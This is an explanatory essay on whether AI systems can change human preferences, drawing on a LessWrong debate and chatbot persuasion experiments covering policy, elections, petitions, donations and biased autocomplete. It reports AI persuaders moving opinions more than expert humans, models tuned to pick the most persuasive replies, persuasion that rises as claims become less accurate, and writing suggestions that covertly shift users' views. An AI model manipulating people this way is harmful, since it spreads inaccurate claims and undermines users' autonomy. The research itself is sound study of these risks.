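# Whether AI systems can shape human preferences, and how easily people can be steered

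## The claim that people are easy to steer, and how influence is measured

A person's preferences depend partly on other people. Parents, friends, teachers, advertisers, broadcasters and political campaigns all try to change what someone chooses or values, and psychologists, economists and political scientists have spent decades measuring how often they succeed. AI systems now exert some of the same influence. Chatbots answer questions and argue for positions, and recommender systems (software that selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicting the user's response) fill social media feeds. The subject here is how far such a system can change a person's preferences, especially when it is much more capable than the person.

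Economists have mostly taken preferences as given. In 1932, Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of how people pursue given ends with scarce means, which left the origin of those ends to other disciplines. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as stable and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. Some writers on advanced AI assume instead that a capable enough system could give people almost any preferences.

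### A dispute about five-year-olds

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2026) criticised economists for applying their ordinary assumptions to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. He made this criticism in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, posted in February 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk. One of the assumptions he thought might fail was that human preferences are stable.

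Kulveit begins by tracing preferences to biological needs, learned tastes and culture. Because people acquire many of their preferences, others can influence them. A five-year-old's parents, for example, can usually change what she wants, sometimes through coercion or manipulation, but often just by pointing out consequences, working out what her wants imply, or putting her in new situations. She is also easy to exploit because she knows much less about the world than they do, and she tends to adopt their religion and their feelings about their country. Kulveit suggests that adults could stand to AGI roughly as the child stands to her parents, and that the gap in ability "may make human preferences easily changeable for AGIs". If it does, he thinks societies may need laws that protect adult minds from some kinds of interference.

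A comment on the essay attacks the comparison, and it contains two people's words. The commenter reproduces an objection by someone else, who pointed out that parents' own spending bends to what their children want, so much so that people aged 35 to 44 go to the cinema in the same pattern as children do. Marketers court children, on this view, because children's preferences are strong. Those preferences are less settled than an adult's and still harder for parents to move than parents hope, because children like what their friends like and what they see alongside the media they enjoy. The commenter then goes further in their own voice. For many of the things parents would like to talk a child out of, they call Kulveit's claim "basically false", and they give the heritability of many traits as the reason. (Twin and adoption research does seem to leave little room for what siblings share at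 home, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Myth* reports, though The Psychologist carried an attack on the assumptions behind twin studies.)

The commenter agrees that sufficiently advanced technology could let someone persuade people into anything, but expects this to come after the period in which AI either causes a catastrophe or does not. They therefore disagree with Kulveit mostly about timing, and about whether family life is evidence for his view at all.

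The cinema example holds up only partly. Advanced Television's *Research* reports some figures from a survey of households in several countries by the research firm Ampere Analysis. Households with young children make up 16% of respondents and 20% of cinema attendance in Germany, and 37% and 39% in Mexico. These families go more often than their share of respondents would predict, by a quarter in Germany and about a twentieth in Mexico, but that falls well short of showing that parents and children have identical habits. Attendance also doesn't measure preferences, since a father who sits through a cartoon may have changed his plans for Saturday without changing his taste in films.

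Readers also argued about the law. Kulveit noted that adults may try to change a child's taste in food but may not try to change her sexual preferences for their own advantage, and he took this rule to protect preferences that are not yet stable. One reader doubted that any law forbids changing a preference. Another answered that lawmakers have no good way to track such a change, so they ban the resulting relationship between an adult and a minor. The commenter who had raised heritability thought these laws, like bans on therapy that claims to alter sexual orientation, exist because the attempts harm children whether or not they succeed. If that is right, the laws are poor evidence that children are easy to steer.

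Even if the objectors are right about parents, it doesn't follow that children's preferences are stable. A girl who ignores her mother but copies her classmates is still very open to influence. The objection bears on the narrower question of whether a more capable agent can choose a direction and get the child to go there. From here on, "steerability" means how far, with how little effort and for how long another agent can move a person's preferences in a direction that the agent chooses. Someone whose preferences change easily may still not be very steerable.

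### Why a changed choice need not be a changed preference

Kulveit's list of what parents do mixes several kinds of influence. Coercion takes options away, and pointing out consequences corrects a belief. New experience is the item on the list most likely to give the child a new taste.

Marta drives to work but could take the bus. She thinks the bus takes fifty minutes, which is a belief and can be proved wrong with a timetable. When a pollster asks how strongly she supports more bus lanes, she answers 60 out of 100. This is an attitude, meaning stated support for or evaluation of something, usually on a scale. She would rather have the privacy of her own car than half an hour to read. This is a preference, meaning a disposition to choose or value one thing over another. Driving to work on Tuesday is behaviour. Marta may also wish she cared less about privacy, or object to an app that tries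 to change her tastes without telling her. These are meta-preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change.

A month later Marta is taking the bus. Perhaps she found out that it takes only thirty minutes, the city opened an express line, her employer began charging for parking, or her colleagues started making remarks about her car. None of these requires a change in what she values. If her employer drops the parking charge and she is driving again on Monday, her preference for driving never went away. The evidence that her preference changed is much stronger if she keeps taking the bus when she has the same information and options as before and nobody is watching.

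One reader of Kulveit's essay argued, as an economist might, that an AGI acting as an extremely persuasive marketer would change only the information and constraints under which people choose, not their preferences. That may often be true. But anyone who assumes enough hidden constraints can describe every change in behaviour this way, and then no observation could count against the claim that preferences are stable.

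Economists call a preference that they infer from choices a revealed preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the inference, which AI researchers have borrowed in order to learn what people want from what they do. Since people make mistakes, the researchers usually assume a noisy version of rational choice, called Boltzmann rationality:

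P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, U(c) is how much she values it, and E[U(c)] is the value she expects from it given her beliefs. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". β is how reliably she picks the option she expects to value most. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking that option.

If Marta expects the bus to be worth one unit less to her than the car, and β is 1, the formula has her taking the bus on 27% of days. If the gap shrinks to half a unit, the share rises to 38%. The gap could shrink because she has learned that the bus is faster or because she has come to like it more. But a distraction that halves β, so that she chooses more carelessly, also gives exactly 38%, without changing her beliefs or tastes. Someone who counts only her bus trips cannot tell these cases apart. The problem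 extends beyond this example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that even a bias towards simpler models cannot rule out absurd readings of the same behaviour, such as that a person is trying to satisfy her preferences as little as possible.

They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, whereas the usual models treat preferences as basic. This makes the line between facts and values less clear than the definitions above suggest. If Marta bases her preference on privacy, time and a sense of duty about the climate, a new fact can change it even if she cares about all three as much as before. A campaign could also change it without teaching her anything, by getting her to give duty more weight. Either would show up as a new preference for the bus, but only the campaign would have changed what she values.

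### How an experiment isolates influence

People who watch a partisan news channel already differed from other people before they started watching, so comparing the two groups shows little about the channel's effect. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a message. With enough participants, the two groups will have about the same mix of ages, opinions and temperaments. If their average outcomes then differ by more than chance would produce, the message is the likely cause. The persuasive effect is the average difference in outcomes between people exposed to an influence and a control group.

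Florida Tech's *Advertising and Child's Age* reports a randomized experiment that bears directly on the dispute about parents. Researchers showed advertisements for healthy or unhealthy food to 304 mostly Hispanic children aged 3 to 12. They randomly assigned the parents to encourage either a healthy choice or whatever the child preferred. Each child then chose a free coupon for something healthy or unhealthy. The advertisements had the most influence on children aged 3 to 5, parents had more influence at ages 6 to 8, and neither affected those aged 9 to 12. These results suggest that the advertisement would influence Kulveit's five-year-old more than her mother would.

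That is a single coupon choice, though, and a seven-year-old who takes the healthy one after a parent urges it may only be obeying. Random assignment shows what caused the choice, but it cannot by itself show that the child now likes vegetables. The age pattern is also uncertain. *The Effects of Food Marketing on Children's Preferences*, an experiment with 133 children aged 5 to 11, found that food commercials raised children's preferences for the advertised products and that younger and older children were equally persuaded.

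Researchers report effects in a few standard units. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, or between two positions on a scale from 0 to 100. If support rises from 40% to 46%, that is a rise of 6 percentage points, but also of 15% relative to its starting level, and a careless headline can exaggerate the effect by confusing the two. When studies use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another on the outcome. If answers about bus lanes have a standard deviation of 25 points and a message moves the average by 5 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the control group to a position above about 58% of it.

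Persistence is the share of the initial effect that remains at a later measurement. If an effect of 6 points shrinks to 2 points after a month, its persistence is one third. Researchers also have to remeasure the control group, because opinion may have drifted for reasons unrelated to the message.

An average effect does not show who changed their minds. An effect of six percentage points could mean that 6 people in every 100 were persuaded and nobody else changed, or that 20 were persuaded and 14 moved the other way. This matters for a claim about steering, because an agent that moves 14 people in the wrong direction doesn't have much control over where anyone ends up.

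### The persuasion rate

Six points is also harder to achieve in some settings than in others. If nine people in ten already agree, there is hardly anyone left to convince, and if half of the intended audience never saw the message, the raw difference makes it look weaker than it was. Economists who study media and advertising correct for both with the persuasion rate, the share of people not already convinced whom a message converts, among those it reaches:

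f = [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × 1 / (1 − y0)

yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group and the control group who hold the view, or do the thing, that the message promotes. eT and eC are the shares of each group who were in fact exposed to the message. y0 is the share who would hold the view if nobody had seen the message, so 1 − y0 is the share still open to conversion.

In a hypothetical experiment, support is 40% in a control group that saw nothing and 46% in a treatment group in which everyone saw the message. Then yT − yC is 0.06, eT − eC is 1, and y0 is 0.40. The persuasion rate is 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%, which means the message persuaded one in ten of the people who would not have been supporters without it.

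The same six-point difference can produce other values of f. If only half of the treatment group saw the message, f doubles to 20%. If everyone in the treatment group saw it but so did a tenth of the control group, f is about 11%, because some of the control group's support came from the message. If support had gone from 90% to 96%, f would be 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%, which sounds like mass conversion but still involves 6 people in every 100. A high persuasion rate therefore needs to be reported with its baseline. The formula also uses net movement, so like any average it can hide opposing effects when a message attracts some people and repels others. It applies only to outcomes with two values, such as voting for a party or not.

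### Four quantities for comparing channels

A chatbot, a news channel and a parent influence people in very different ways. Comparing them requires knowing how many people each one reaches, how large its effect is, how long the effect lasts, and whether it changes what people believe about the facts or what they value.

Reach is the share of the intended audience that receives an influence and attends to it. Experimenters usually secure it by paying people to read or watch, but outside the laboratory it can be the hardest part. If the invented message above goes out to 1,000 people and 200 attend to it, an effect of 6 percentage points wins over a net 12 of them. If a third of that effect lasts a month, 4 of the original 1,000 still hold the new view. This estimate is rough, because people who choose to attend may be easier or harder to persuade than people who don't. It also covers only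 a single message. The effect of a daily influence may add up, or people may tire of it, and we can't tell which from one exposure. Even 4 votes in a thousand can decide a close election.

Changing someone's beliefs about facts differs in kind from changing their values, and multiplying the size of an effect can't show which one happened. Researchers can test for the difference by correcting the facts afterwards. If Marta started taking the bus because an app told her the trip takes thirty minutes, and she stops when she learns it takes fifty, the app had changed her belief about the trip but not her tastes. If she keeps taking the bus even though she still has her car and could park for free at her destination, the app may have changed what she wants. Habit could produce the same result, so the test needs time and preferably another choice that the new preference should affect.

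## Persuasion in conversation with a chatbot

Since the end of 2024, researchers have run well over 100,000 text conversations in which an AI system tries to change someone's mind, mostly about politics. Nearly all of these experiments measure attitudes, and a few also measure what people do afterwards. They show fairly clearly how much a capable system can influence an adult in a single conversation.

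### One experiment from start to finish

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

In the first three experiments, a participant answers three questions about how much she agrees with one of ten British policy stances, and her average answer gives a score from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns her to chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, in the control group, an AI system that discusses a neutral, non-political topic. Nobody tells her whether her partner is a person. The two take turns typing, and she may leave after the second turn. The median conversation lasts six turns and 14 minutes. She then answers the same three questions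 again.

The control group has a chat too, because someone may agree more readily after any pleasant conversation, whatever it was about.

The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers told each to argue with facts and evidence. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to champion debaters. Effects are in percentage points relative to the control chat.

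| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | A four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues seven days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

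The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 tournament entrants. The canvassers came from a British firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had won world championships. The debaters also chose the issues everyone argued about, and the best of them could win £1,000.

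During coaching, debaters saw their old conversations and how far each one had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead after coaching, in the last row of the table, comes from a separate analysis in which it had led the same debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. Coaching therefore narrowed the gap by more than the table suggests.

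Even the highest estimate for any one person, 9.9 points, was below the AI's average of 13.9 in the same analysis. Among participants who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some opponents would have crossed the midpoint after a neutral chat too, so these shares aren't persuasion rates, but the gap between AI and humans is large.

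### Speed and the number of claims

Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each one. The AI wrote 294 words and replied in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers tested a version of the AI that waited about as long as a debater and wrote messages of about the same length. This version only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. Its conversations ran longer, at 6.4 turns against 4.7, so the debaters may have been slightly more persuasive per message.

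The restrictions cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they felt they had learned from it. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

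This is good evidence that the AI is more persuasive because it says more, but it doesn't show why saying more works. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and a long, instant reply differs from a short, slow one in other ways. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims in it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were poor at noticing false claims, and that false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

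*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) suggested that AI persuades better because it writes with more conviction. The newer experiments count against this, because their AI persuaders used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and adjusting for such language did not reduce the AI's lead.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

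An earlier and larger project had linked persuasion to the number of claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after, as in the contest with debaters. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant, to see which affected persuasion.

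Hackenburg and colleagues first checked that conversation persuades people more than a written message does. Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a message moved people by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did not find this in their American studies, where neither interactive messages nor messages customized to the reader clearly beat a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments are much larger, so they should probably count for more on this point.

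Bigger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training went with a gain of about 1.6 points. Later training, called post-training, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different post-training differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of training made the difference.

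The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. In one method, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's view. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's view most. This added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3 points for open-source models. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Training a model to imitate successful conversations produced no detectable gain.

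Instructions had a similar influence. A model moved people by 8.3 points when the researchers told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 when they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Personalization, which many people fear most, had much less effect. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it, and some also received details such as age, gender and party. On average, this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5.

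The gain from personalization was small, though it should have been large if the chatbots could find the words that would move a particular person. The models seem mostly to have made the same good general case to everyone. But a short questionnaire contains far less information about a person than months of her messages would, so this result is weak evidence about a system that knows her well.

Persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and 78% when they gave it other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and would move those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.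 Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

Advice to use facts does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven commercial models from 2025 on 19,145 people. The bots discussed a $15 federal minimum wage or whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate at state colleges. In the second of two experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The differences between models next to each other in this ranking are small compared with the uncertainty, though Claude models also came first and Grok last in the first experiment.

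Adding facts does not always seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. Instructions to use facts raised Claude's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, and made no clear difference on average across all models. Chen and colleagues also found that conversations with more named sources and statistics were no more persuasive than others, while those in which the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, were much more persuasive. These findings are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest action to people who already seem receptive. The measure of named sources and statistics was also a rating, not a count of claims.

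The models beat campaign advertising in this study. On college fees, chatbots in the first experiment raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the conversations had a median of seven turns. These figures also look larger than those from the British experiments partly because they count people on each side of a cutoff. Someone who moves from undecided to mild support counts fully as a new supporter, even though their position on a 100-point scale might change very little.

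### Three elections

Changing people's minds about presidential candidates is a harder test of persuasion than changing their minds about obscure policies. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and the researchers then randomly assigned each of them a chatbot that supported one of the two. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

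*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris bot that talked about policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), bots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Removing facts from a bot's arguments made the bot much less persuasive.

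Rand told AFP, in a story carried by Free Malaysia Today, that about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants and about one in 25 Americans changed how they said they would vote. He added that intentions aren't votes. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the bot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they see their own. This weakens a voter's preference between the two candidates but usually doesn't change which one they favour.

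The bots had less effect on people who supported the candidate they argued for than on people who opposed that candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also mentions an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached double digits. One plausible explanation is that a few minutes of argument matter less when people have already heard a lot about the choice, as most Americans had about Trump. But four contests are too few to be sure, and they differed in many other ways.

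### How much is left later

Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month. In one of the British experiments with 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after a month and found that 36% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

In a much longer follow-up to the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% of it persisted. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans'.

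The small effect that remained is some evidence against an old worry about such experiments, that people change their answers to please the researchers, because those people would have little reason to give a similar answer ten months later. The follow-up also shows that one conversation has little long-term effect. On average, a person who moved from 40 to 53 on the day would be at about 42 by the following summer. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

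### Signing and giving

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI can get people to act as well as agree. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with a chatbot about one of several real petitions, on subjects like nuclear weapons, farm animals and child poverty. A control group talked with a chatbot about something non-political. Participants counted as signatories only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization and pressed the button.

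The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the organization behind the petition about 8 pence more from their study bonus. These are large effects for conversations that lasted about seven minutes.

The researchers then compared versions of the chatbot and found little relationship between how much a version raised support for a petition and how much it increased signing. A strong relationship would be expected if changing people's attitudes is what gets them to act. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. In the second experiment, a version that gave facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the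 worst at collecting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A version that could combine all the strategies, including emotional appeals, plans for when and how to act, and small commitments that led to larger ones, raised signing by 23.7 points.

Eight or 15 versions is a small sample for estimating a correlation. All the strategies in the second experiment also worked fairly well at getting signatures, which left little variation for attitudes to explain. The result means that a chatbot's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, but it does not prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated.

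An exploratory analysis gives a likely reason. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but they increased signing mostly among people who did. For example, a man who has always thought the country should protect its old trees, but has never signed anything about it, might sign a petition after a chatbot tells him about it, asks whether he'd like to help and shows him how. He already wanted to keep the trees, and the conversation gave him a chance to act on that preference.

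Political scientists distinguish persuasion from mobilization, which means getting people to act on preferences they already have. Mobilization can change election results and add signatures to petitions, and that may be all a campaign cares about. But it is weak evidence that preferences themselves can be changed. An agent that can only mobilize people cannot steer them in any direction it likes, because it needs to find enough people who already lean that way.

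Some of the behaviour fits this account less well. In the second experiment, participants could direct a small sum to the petition's sponsor or to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, and the conversations raised the share who chose the sponsor by 6.1 percentage points. Since participants were choosing between two causes, the conversations changed how they compared them. They may have come to value the sponsor's cause more, or they may only have learned what the sponsor does while hearing nothing about GiveWell.

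Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI against human canvassers with real money at stake. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to work by text, so they couldn't use the facial expressions and tone of voice they might rely on in the street.

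About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same participants another £1 and asked again. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. If the conversations had made people care more about distant children, some of that should have shown up in the second decision. The researchers could have missed a small lasting effect, but the result fits a momentary push to give better than a new preference for giving.

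### Do facts change values?

A person may come to support a policy because her beliefs about its effects have changed, or because she cares more about those effects. An experiment that measures only her support doesn't show which happened.

Most of the indirect evidence suggests that chatbots persuade people by changing their beliefs. In the petition experiments, the more people said they learned from a version of the chatbot, the more it tended to change their attitudes, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment. Across the 707 issues, a plain instruction to persuade worked better than two strategies that rely less on facts: moral reframing, which ties an argument to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which uses non-judgemental listening and personal stories. Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders who relied on stories, questions or their partner's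 values did no better than those who relied on information.

A chatbot can also be more persuasive than people on questions where values hardly matter, without changing what anyone wants. Liu and colleagues had people answer quiz questions for money while a partner tried to talk them into the right or the wrong answer. In 67.5% of cases, quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, who were also paid for succeeding. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. The AI's influence weakened over successive questions as people learned that it was unreliable, but the human persuaders' influence did not.

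None of this rules out a change in values. Moral reframing is a poor test of whether values change, because it appeals to values the listener already holds. Facts can also change what people care about. One of the petitions was about the treatment of mother pigs, and a person who learns how farmers keep them might only learn something about farming, or might start to care about pigs for the first time. Counting the claims in her conversation wouldn't show which happened, but asking her weeks later how much she cares about animals in general might.

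Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI can change people's moral stance, citing a 2026 paper in *Cognition* by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. But people can defer to advice without acquiring a new value. Someone who follows a friend's advice about whether to report a colleague may trust the friend's judgement while caring about loyalty and honesty as much as before.

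### People who are paid to listen

The researchers paid almost everyone in these experiments, and the participants had agreed in advance to have a conversation, so getting them to engage was hardly a problem. Waldron reports that Rand calls getting people to engage with a political bot at all "a high bar to clear". The experiments with 707 issues suggest that participants weren't interested only in the money, since they could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but stayed for seven on average. However, they had set aside the time, and had no television on and no competing messages to read.

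The participants also heard only one side. During an election, a voter who talks to a Conservative chatbot may also see a Liberal advertisement and argue with her sister. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside an experiment can also ignore a source or avoid it. The effect shrank by three fifths in a month without anyone deliberately countering it, and it could shrink faster if someone did.

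The experiments may also understate what AI could do because each one tested a brief text conversation with a stranger, and a person may listen differently to a chatbot that she has relied on for a year. Giving away 20 pence or an email address, the kind of action these studies measured, is much easier than changing one's vote, so it's hard to tell from them how the effects would change with higher stakes. The AI's lead over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, which were defined by age, politics, personality and other traits. But everyone in those groups had signed up for online studies, and people who would refuse such a conversation may be harder to persuade.

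## Slanted answers, writing suggestions and the problem of reach

In the experiments so far, people sat down to discuss a particular issue. Most people who open a chatbot want something else, such as a recipe, a cover letter or help choosing a kettle. They haven't agreed to hear an argument and may not notice one. The influence could be weaker because it has to fit around their task, or stronger because they have no reason to resist it.

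### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

An AI writing assistant predicts how a sentence might continue and offers the words to the writer, who can accept or ignore them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested whether slanted suggestions change the writer's opinion as well as the text. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people and preregistered both, meaning they fixed their plans before collecting the data.

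Participants wrote about a public question, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. The assistant's suggestions favoured one side, and a survey after the task found that the writers' attitudes had moved towards that side. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the researchers gave the assistant a left-wing slant on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and a right-wing slant on fracking and voting rights for convicts. Attitudes shifted in both directions.

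Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale's range, close to the 13 points out of 100 that AI persuaders achieved in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with debaters. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and scales, but autocomplete seems to have moved people about as much as a quarter of an hour of arguing with an AI.

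The suggestions also had more influence than similar material shown as static text, so the arguments alone can't explain the effect. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* gives the researchers' explanation, which is that users end up writing the biased view themselves, and psychologists have found that writing a view can change the writer's attitude. But Particle.news reports that attitudes also moved among people who didn't accept the suggested text. If so, writing the assistant's words can't fully explain the effect. Someone who rejects a suggestion has still read it while deciding what to say, and she may make the same point in her own words.

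AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an earlier project by the same group, in which most participants didn't realise the assistant was biased. Naaman's explanation was that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

These experiments can't show how much of the shift lasts. A person who has just written three paragraphs against the death penalty may be reluctant to contradict herself in a survey minutes later, even if she'd give her old answer the following week.

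### When warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because both methods had protected people from misinformation in earlier research.

Warnings have worked better in conversations. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. Telling participants that a chatbot was trying to persuade them also reduced its effect in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political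 persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation reduced the effect too.

Telling people that an AI wrote a text does very little to make it less persuasive. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments. Some were told that an AI had written the arguments, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the source. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points on average whatever the label, although over 90% of those who saw a label believed it.

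These results may differ because a warning helps when it gives people a reason to argue back and they have a chance to do so. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, warned participants pushed back more and were less receptive. An authorship label gives no reason to doubt the argument. A writer who knows that her assistant is biased has a reason, but she has nobody to argue with and still has to finish her paragraph. This explanation is a guess based on a few studies with different warnings and topics, and no experiment has yet compared the same warning in conversations and writing suggestions. Even in conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning left 72% of the effect in place.

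### Slant in ordinary answers

Researchers chose the slant in all these experiments, but commercial chatbots may also give slanted answers that nobody asked for. A Princeton team tried to measure this during the 2026 American midterm elections. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports preliminary results from 167 users in five states with close Senate races. The users installed a browser extension that put the same election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, asking each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer for partisan slant, with no information about which setting had produced it.

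Memory changed the slant of ChatGPT's answers by 0.16 standard deviations beyond the usual variation when someone repeats a question. The answers leaned towards the user's own party by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance, though the team had found a similar lean in an audit before the election. ChatGPT seldom told people how to vote. When users named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom they should have voted for, it picked a better match in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the election.

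The audit measured answers but not their effect on people. If the lean is real, it is evidence against steering in the sense used here, because a chatbot that leans towards each user's party pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. It might entrench people's existing views, but it wouldn't move them towards views its owner had chosen.

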